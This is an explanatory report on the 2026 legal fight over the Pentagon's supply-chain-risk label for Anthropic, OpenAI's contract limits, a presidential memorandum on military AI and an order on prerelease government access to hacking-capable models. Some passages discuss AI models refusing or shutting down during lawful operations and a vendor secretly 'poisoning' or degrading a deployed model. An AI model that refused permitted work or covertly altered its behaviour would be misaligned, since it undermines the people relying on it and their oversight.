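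A penalty that large should have been more than enough to sway a developer that cared only about money and expected the penalty to last. Anthropic refused, so it must have valued its limits very highly, expected the courts to step in, or feared that it would lose staff and customers if it gave in. Expecting the courts to help was reasonable, because the broadest part of the threat had no basis in law and Amodei believed that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

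### The first rulings, in March and April

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended the section 3252 designation and both social media directives while the case continued. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the court in Washington had ruled.

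On 8 April that court, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the two decisions together left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

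The April order did not settle the merits, but it hinted at what was coming. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the judges as calling Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation. If the refusal was the cause, Anthropic would struggle to show that the Pentagon had punished it for its public statements.

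At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said of the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the designation was a spectacular overreach.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

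On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, and asked whether its other actions were lawful.

To win its free-speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. It argued that a silent refusal would have worried it just as much, and that it had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only after the company refused the contract term. Lin answered that the Pentagon had also tolerated the two limits for years, and had meanwhile given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance. The record contained no mention of supply-chain risk until after the dispute became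 public. By then, Trump, Hegseth and Michael had all complained about Anthropic's attitude or its dealings with the press.

She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. The Constitution normally requires this when the government damages a company's reputation and also takes away a legal right, in this case the right to compete for federal work. Earlier notice might have changed the outcome, because the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a technical mistake. Michael had feared that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a model does not change once it runs on the Pentagon's systems and that the company cannot access it, shut it down or see what users type. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before anyone uses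 it.

This evidence also bears on the worries listed in Wei and Shu's paper on decision sovereignty. A developer that cannot reach a deployed model cannot suspend it in a crisis, but it can still influence the customer through the next version, and that became the government's argument. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off access during an operation. A week later he discussed only updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future model, and said that real-time access had not been its true concern. Lin considered this a shifting justification. She added that any supplier of opaque software could plant a hidden flaw. Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

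She held that the words "adversary", "sabotage" and "subvert" in section 3252 concern covert attacks, not a company openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. It did not tell Congress what less intrusive measures it had considered. Its own rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic.

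Lin was plainly troubled by how far the government's position might extend. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

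### The appeals court's ruling against it

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined, and Henderson dissented.

Katsas started from the wider definition in the 2018 Act, under which "any person" can pose a risk, for example if they "manipulate" a product to deny its function. In his view, Anthropic does this by training Claude to behave in certain ways, even if the company has "noble intentions". Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic presented evidence that it had no kill switch, but he replied that each new version carries the company's choices and that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting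 of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

This is a serious argument, since a commander doesn't much care whether a model fails because of sabotage or because its developer trained it to be cautious. But the reading is very broad. Every developer shapes its model through training, and every safeguard denies some function, so almost any frontier model would qualify as a risk whenever the Pentagon disliked one of its refusals. Katsas's reasoning also doesn't fit the facts of this case well, because Anthropic's two limits for Pentagon users were contract terms that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

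Katsas also rejected Anthropic's procedural arguments. Hegseth had claimed urgency and given no advance notice, but the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, received a reply and upheld its decision on 3 June. The majority held that the lack of notice had done no harm, since Anthropic had by then made its case and lost. It also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude. On speech, the majority accepted that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

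Henderson read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it requires deliberate subversion and deception. In her view, the 2018 Act was not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

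Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The different statutes explain part of the split. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, because its definition is narrower. That section covers adversaries who subvert systems, while the other statute covers any person who manipulates a product. If "manipulate" has its ordinary dictionary meaning, a company can fall under the second statute without falling under section 3252.

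The courts also reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors. Neither has much to do with the safety of a Pentagon network, so both look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only a decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is easier to defend.

On free speech, the judges drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events, and the statutes do not explain why. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's conclusion because it came two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied the designation to one contract term, which suggests that signing would have prevented it. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's, since it lists Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin also cited a government filing in which the Pentagon said it feared secret changes to the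 model regardless of the contract's terms, and she took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the designation. The evidence does not show that either motive was the only one, but the contract term probably explains why the Pentagon wanted to replace Anthropic, and anger at the public criticism better explains why it went so much further.

The judges also differed on how far to trust the Pentagon's predictions. Lin wanted a concrete reason to believe that Anthropic would tamper with a model, and noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version. The D.C. Circuit majority considered the possibility of failure sufficient and let the Pentagon judge how serious it was.

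### After the September ruling

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also repeats the complaints about missing notice and retaliation, and says the decision conflicts with Lin's.

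The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent and the conflict with the California ruling also make a rehearing more likely. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that observers expected the government to appeal Lin's decision.

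The Pentagon has not waited for the case to end before moving away from Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. A later victory for Anthropic would remove the designation, but the Pentagon would have no obligation to use its models again. Contractors may also move away from Anthropic. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than the designation requires.

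Other officials have been keen to work with Anthropic. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model with strong hacking abilities, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. The government's interest also gave the company some bargaining power, since the contract dispute had not made Mythos less useful.

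### Who should set limits on military use

The lawsuits concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, and do not settle who should decide what soldiers and spies can do with AI.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the decision belongs to the government. Joel Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and his was the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, against fifteen for Anthropic. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it may not sell the military a system that operations depend on while keeping control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then cannot be sure the system will work when they need it. Hegseth added that the president and the American people should decide the fate of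 the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. A military that buys from eight developers would also have to train its staff to follow eight usage policies, which might conflict.

The main reply is that this argument justifies only buying from someone else. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels but instead used a rarely invoked law. An early analysis in Lawfare also granted that Claude raised real questions about the vendor's reliability, but concluded that the designation went beyond what the statute authorised. Thayer's side could answer that switching is a poor remedy when one model is much better than the rest,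 or when Anthropic's technology is buried in a subcontractor's software. The quick transition of 2026 suggests that the Pentagon could manage without Claude, though Lin's record contains little about how well the replacements perform.

Amodei makes the best case for the supplier, which is that a developer knows how its model fails and should be able to refuse to sell it for a job it can't do safely. A maker of aircraft parts might likewise refuse to certify a part for a speed at which it breaks. He wrote that Anthropic would "not knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He also said the company had never objected to particular operations and wanted only two limits, fixed in advance. Employees of OpenAI and Google, former service secretaries and retired officers, civil liberties groups and Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic in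 the D.C. Circuit. Their reasons differed, and they may not all want developers to make rules for the military.

This argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic can test whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer. But whether the government should be able to buy location data on millions of people is a political question, and knowledge of machine learning gives Amodei no special standing to answer it. The Pentagon can also reply that it tests every model itself, so it need not take the developer's word even on reliability. And Anthropic's limits may change with its leadership or finances, while a citizen who likes them has no way to make the company keep them. OpenAI deleted its ban on military uses in 2024, and Anthropic gave up most of its own restrictions during these negotiations.

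That is a reason to prefer the legislature, and Amodei's statement provides much of the argument. Where mass surveillance is still legal, he wrote, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. If so, the natural remedy is to change the law. A statute would do more than any contract term to meet Khlaaf's objection to guardrails set by companies, and members of Congress would have to defend it in public. The Pentagon would also find a statute hard to oppose on its own principles, because it says it will follow the law and nothing else. A new ban from Congress would narrow "any lawful use" in every contract at once, without renegotiation.

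The obvious objection is that Congress has not acted. Amodei notes that the government can still legally buy personal data without a warrant, despite opposition from both parties. Legislators also see little of what happens on classified networks, and a ban precise enough to enforce could be out of date after a few new models. The delay matters more under a lawful-use term, which lets the Pentagon do anything Congress has not forbidden. Amodei can therefore defend his limits as a stopgap until Congress passes a statute, but if only one developer keeps them, they will do little once the Pentagon has bought from its competitors.

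## The agreements that followed, and the presidential memorandum on military AI

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, a few hours after the government's break with Anthropic. The agreement covered classified networks, where Claude had until recently been the only authorised model, according to Fortune (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the same two uses over which Hegseth had just rejected Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* records observers' suspicion that OpenAI's guarantees must be weaker. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The parts of the contract it published are enough to check some of these claims.

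### OpenAI's terms on surveillance

The published text opens with a lawful-use term, and the first version of the limit on surveillance added little to it. Intelligence work had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and with a list of existing statutes and orders. The contract also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". A surveillance programme that had some constraints, or that the listed laws allowed, would arguably have been permitted. The wording did not address Amodei's main example, the personal records that the government can legally buy.

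After widespread criticism, OpenAI announced two more clauses on 2 March. The first forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" to spy on Americans inside the United States. The second explains that the ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. Together, the clauses close much of the gap Amodei had described. As written, the ban is broader than Anthropic's limit, which concerned mass surveillance, because it would also protect a single person from being tracked.

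The new clauses still have weaknesses. The first begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as restricting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Because the clauses use the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", they do not cover information about Americans that a model gathers while an analyst is looking for something else, and Amodei had worried about that too. The Intercept (2026) said OpenAI's "muddled messaging" during the week only raised further doubts.

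Even so, the Pentagon accepted wording about purchased data three days after breaking with Anthropic, which had asked for protection against the same practice, so it can't have found the substance of Anthropic's limit wholly unacceptable. In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) had reported a more practical objection from an official, that the two forbidden categories had large grey areas and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier. But "deliberate tracking" has grey areas as well. By March the Pentagon may have cared more about which company was asking, or about who would interpret the limit, than about what the limit covered.

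### OpenAI's terms on the use of force

OpenAI says its second red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids the model to direct such weapons independently only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It does not prohibit this use where the law and the Pentagon's own policy allow a weapon to operate without human control. Anthropic had asked for a plain exclusion of fully autonomous weapons until the models were reliable enough.

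The most important policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and it sets rules for testing and for senior officials' review of certain weapons. It does not ban autonomous weapons. A commander may satisfy the requirement for judgment by deciding to launch a weapon that then finds its own target. It is therefore doubtful that the directive ever "requires human control" in the sense most readers of OpenAI's announcement would have assumed.

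OpenAI says a later change of policy would make no difference, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. In the published text, the sentence that requires testing of AI in autonomous systems supports this, because it cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. But the sentence about human control cites no date, so the Pentagon could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force when someone uses the model.

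OpenAI put more weight on technical safeguards. It supplies its models only through the cloud, so they run in data centres and not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. It also runs its own "safety stack", which includes programs called classifiers that detect forbidden requests, and it keeps the right to update them. It argues that this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had no similar way to check, since it could not see what Pentagon users typed.

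The cloud rule makes some weapons impossible, especially those that must keep working when an enemy jams their radio link. But a model in a data centre can still choose a target and send the coordinates to a drone that needs no AI of its own. A classifier might detect the request for a target, but it could not easily determine whether a person would check the answer.

| Limit | What the contract itself forbids | What depends on existing law or policy | Technical safeguard |
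|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Deliberate tracking, even with purchased data | Handling of private information in intelligence work; any role in domestic law enforcement | Classifiers |
| Autonomous weapons | Nothing further | Human control, where policy requires it; testing before deployment | Cloud-only supply; classifiers |
| High-stakes automated decisions | Nothing further | Human approval, where policy requires it | Classifiers |

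OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a breach, "as with any contract". It also asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government it opposed the supply-chain-risk designation.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. The companies were SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The White House's *Fact Sheet* of early June reports eight companies in the May agreements, so another presumably joined soon after the announcement.

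Only some of these companies compete directly with Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are large cloud providers, and NVIDIA makes most of the chips on which the models run. NVIDIA also publishes open-weight models called Nemotron, which the Pentagon can keep running indefinitely, even if NVIDIA later objects to how they are used. These models may be weaker than the best closed ones, but the Pentagon would still have them after a dispute with any supplier.

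OpenAI had described its red lines as "generally shared by several other frontier labs". If those labs had all insisted on them together, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier of a top model without such limits, as in the invented example of models A and B. OpenAI's contract keeps the red lines in a conditional form that the Pentagon could accept. It is unclear whether Google or SpaceX obtained even these terms, because their classified agreements are not public.

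Some Google employees objected to the company's return to military work. Nolan judged that they had little leverage, and the number of companies that signed helps explain why. When staff forced Google out of Project Maven, the Pentagon had to find a replacement. If Google had withdrawn in 2026, several other suppliers would already have been on the same networks. Employees could still argue that Google should not take part, but it had become much harder to argue that a refusal would prevent anything.

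### What the memorandum orders

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It applies to what it calls the national security enterprise, meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that run national security systems. It replaces President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25.

Section 2(c) deals with control of a system after the government has bought it. Agencies must make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system on which personnel depend, without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether the exception for approval covers all of these acts or only modification. In the fact sheet, it also covers disabling and degrading, which is the more natural policy because the Pentagon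 may want a supplier to shut down a faulty system.

The memorandum's test is what a company could do, whatever its intentions. On the evidence it gave in court, Anthropic would have passed much of this test, because it could not reach a model once that model was running on the Pentagon's systems. OpenAI has more of a problem because it runs the safety stack itself and can update the classifiers, and a stricter classifier may well "degrade" the system or prevent a use. OpenAI could ask for approval of every update, but its power to check on the Pentagon independently would then depend on the Pentagon's consent. Its right to terminate after a breach also fits badly with a rule that no company may be able to prevent use. The clause therefore leaves the technical safeguards that OpenAI advertised as stronger than Anthropic's more exposed than Anthropic's contract terms were.

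Under section 3(b), agency heads must, as far as the law allows, terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. They may terminate a contract "for default", meaning the contractor is at fault, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, for example for urgent operations, testing or sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

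The memorandum leaves "pattern of conduct" undefined. A company that repeatedly blocked lawful missions would qualify, but it is unclear whether one that twice asked for a limit in negotiations would. A company also can't rely on the memorandum in court, because a closing provision says it creates no enforceable rights. However, the penalty is milder than the one Anthropic faced. It ends existing contracts but does not order military contractors to stop using the company's products in their own work, so it would not affect a developer that never sells to these agencies.

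Other provisions make suppliers easier to replace. Section 4(a) gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their procurement so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". Section 4(b) calls for a plan for high-security computing centres and a range for testing AI. Section 2(b) allows agencies to customise commercial models, or develop their own where a commercial product doesn't meet their needs.

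On surveillance, section 2(d) bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" activities. It does not mention the legal purchase of personal data, so OpenAI's amended contract protects Americans better than the president's policy does, at least on paper.

### How one dispute became general policy

Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that Hegseth's January order applied the lawful-use term to every AI vendor, not just Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal was the first serious test of that order. If the Pentagon had given way, other developers would have had good reason to ask for exceptions too. Instead, OpenAI signed a contract containing the term, and in May the Pentagon announced a group of similar agreements. By June, accepting the term was normal practice among the suppliers on classified networks.

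The phrase "any lawful use" does not appear in the memorandum. The Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes section 3(b) as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Officials will probably apply it this way, but the text is about a company's capability to interfere with a system. A developer could accept section 2(c) in full, give up every means of switching its model off, and still ask for a contract term that forbids a particular use.

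The rule on interference comes more clearly from the dispute. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael justified Anthropic's designation by the fear that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Three months later the president told all national security agencies to guard against any supplier doing so. Judge Lin's later criticism was that any vendor of opaque software could plant a hidden flaw. This counts against singling out Anthropic, but it is a fairly good argument for a rule that covers all suppliers.

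The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements. If they do, the standard terms will already include those requirements when talks with a new supplier begin, and the supplier will have to negotiate any exception. The memorandum did not need a vote in Congress, and a later president can rescind it, as Trump rescinded Biden's.

### The missing revision of Directive 3000.09

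Section 3(a) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires annual reviews after that. No revised text had become public by early December. The Pentagon cleared the 2023 version for public release, but the memorandum does not require the new one to be released. A classified annex to the memorandum was due the same day, and outsiders might never learn whether it exists or what it permits.

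The delay affects OpenAI's contract directly, because the contract's limit on autonomous weapons follows the Pentagon's policy. The president has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that policy, which defines the Pentagon's own obligations under the contract. A stricter directive would tighten the limit without any negotiation, while a looser one would weaken it unless OpenAI is right that its contract preserves the rules of early 2026.

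The Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead with an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Either the planners are working under the 2023 directive or they have a newer one that the public hasn't seen.

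Experts disagree about how much the revision should change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the explosive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers a limited update, though he too considers the lack of agreement on what the term means a serious problem. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive also lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

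An example from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, shows why the definition matters. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar denied that AI picks the targets, but four hours for 1,000 strikes leaves about 14 seconds for each. If nobody else examines the targets, the planner hardly has time to check them before approving them. Such software would normally count as a decision-support system because a person makes the final decision, so a limit on autonomous weapons would not apply to it.

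CSIS's broader definition would bring this kind of planning under closer review. It might also cover much harmless software and slow its approval, which is presumably why a narrower update has supporters. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes a duty to notify Congress of waivers under the directive. That duty is of limited use if the revised directive requires fewer waivers.

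### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

In February the Pentagon could not easily have carried out its threat. One official told Axios that there would "have to be an orderly replacement" if it dropped Anthropic. Michael later recalled telling Hegseth how much the department might depend on one supplier without an alternative, which he called "a whoa moment for the whole leadership", according to Fortune. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for such dependence, although it had lasted through the first year of Trump's second term.

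The Pentagon could not immediately stop using Claude. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that American forces used it in the war with Iran after Trump ordered it phased out. According to Scientific American, replacing it takes a long time because engineers have to remove each connection to other software separately, and a new model must pass security reviews before it can enter a classified system. Even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take months. Each model also has its own typical errors, so people who have learned to spot Claude's must learn to spot its successor's.

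Michael estimated, however, that the move was about 90% complete by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports him saying that all the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which sorts and analyses intelligence, had moved months earlier. In October Sankar said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic, with no effect on operations. He said it now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as well as open-weight ones, and that application developers could choose among them.

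The change sounds less smooth in other accounts. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report based on the BBC's coverage, gives the end of August as the original target, which matches Trump's six-month deadline. The work ran into October because Claude was part of so many systems. The accounts differ by only a few weeks on when the move ended, but they don't establish how much money it took or how much quality was lost.

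Michael said that troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the fight against Anthropic, and Sankar's company profits from letting customers switch between models, so both had reasons to call the change a success. Neither published a test. One official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the Pentagon's platform, which did not let him build agents or connect the model to his inbox, so the comparison does not show that Claude is better than the models that replaced it.

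The episode suggests that a leading developer can be hard to replace for about six months but fairly easy to replace after that. Anthropic's bargaining power was greatest in February, when the Pentagon had no other model in place on its classified networks, and it shrank as each system switched to another model. Unless its model can do something important that no rival's can, a future supplier will probably have less bargaining power even at the start, because several competitors' models are already installed.

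### The case for and against the memorandum

The administration's main argument is that soldiers must be able to count on a system when they need it. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, makes the most careful version of this case. In his view, the government depends on a technology that it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from", and the memorandum is meant to manage that weakness. Contracts and help with security give companies reasons to cooperate, the threat of termination deters them from interfering, and a choice of suppliers keeps any one of them from becoming a choke point. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco gives the view of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed the updated policies and the effort to recruit technical staff.

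Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, also finds more continuity than the White House admits. Officials of both parties have long wanted human commanders to answer for how the armed forces use AI, and he considers an update to Directive 3000.09 sensible in principle, but he has doubts about the people who will carry out the policy. He argues that an administration that has spent 18 months treating its power as unlimited will not persuade many people with a promise of accountability. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, is harsher and says the memorandum gives "lip service" to civil liberties.

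Section 2(c) is the easiest part to defend. A person can support both of Anthropic's limits and still think no company should be able to disable a military system during an operation. Section 3(b) is harder to justify, because its vague standard may discourage a developer from reporting a danger or asking for a restriction that it has good technical reasons for. Horowitz also asks how the United States benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. Defenders can point to the quick replacement of Claude, but this answers him only if the other developers keep up.

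Nguyen says the memorandum leaves open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress may decide what counts as lawful. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules into statute, so that a later president would find them harder to remove. But a statute that only repeats the ban on unlawful surveillance would still allow the purchases of personal data that worried Amodei, so Congress would have to decide on those separately.

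The memorandum also changes who sees the evidence about military AI. As Nguyen describes it, Biden's framework sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing and pressed for shared international norms. Trump's moves the testing inside the national security agencies. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must submit their standard test methods to two White House officials for review before any publication. The memorandum's only instruction about allies is that the State Department should work with them on threats from foreign AI and share intelligence findings "as appropriate". Other governments may therefore learn much more from Washington about the dangers of Chinese models than about the faults of the American models that US forces use.

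## Government control over who may use a new model

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was so good at hacking. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, which is useful both for breaking into systems and for repairing them. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool.

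According to news reports, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, was one government recipient. Anthropic also had Glasswing partners abroad, but in its June posts it called them only "international partners" and did not say which governments, if any, were among them.

A company that restricts a model in this way decides which organisations can defend themselves first. Banks in the programme could start looking for flaws in their systems in April, while others had to hope that nobody found theirs. Anthropic knew the model best and could act at once, whereas a public process might have taken months. But a company has commercial reasons to favour large customers, and organisations it passes over have nowhere to appeal.

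American officials soon wanted a part in deciding who may use a new model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, describes ten weeks of work with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and national security agencies on the approach that became an executive order. That work must have started around 20 April, while Anthropic was suing the government in two courts.

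### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump signed the executive order on 2 June, three days before his memorandum on military AI. In May he had rejected a draft that gave the government 90 days of access to a new model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Under the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government asks for at most 30 days.

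The order puts three officials in charge of the new system: the Treasury secretary, the defence secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies and services such as power and water. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they had until 1 August to build a classified set of tests of how well a model can hack. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

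By the same date they had to design a voluntary framework for prerelease access. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If so, it can let the government use the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get early access. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", who receive it ahead of the public, although Breaking Defense describes them as a period before publication. The order sets no limit on how long after the partners the public gets the model.

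The Treasury also leads a clearinghouse for software flaws, together with the NSA and CISA. If fifty organisations run the same model on the same program, they will find many of the same flaws and swamp the people who maintain it with duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the searches, check the results and decide which flaws to fix first. The order gives no reason for putting the Treasury in charge, though banks are an obvious target. CISA's tasks include helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A company choosing its own partners might well have overlooked these organisations.

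Section 3(c) says that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Breaking Defense notes that developers still cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. This is less of an imposition than it sounds, because the NSA could test any model once it was on sale, and a developer who refused to cooperate would deny it only early access. The words "in this section" had a greater effect because they left other laws untouched, and ten days later the Commerce Department used two of those laws to impose a licence requirement.

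The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered model. The tests are also secret, which is reasonable because if the threshold were published, a developer could train a model to score just below it and hostile states could learn what worries the NSA. But a foreign government that hears of a new covered model learns only that an American intelligence agency considers it dangerous.

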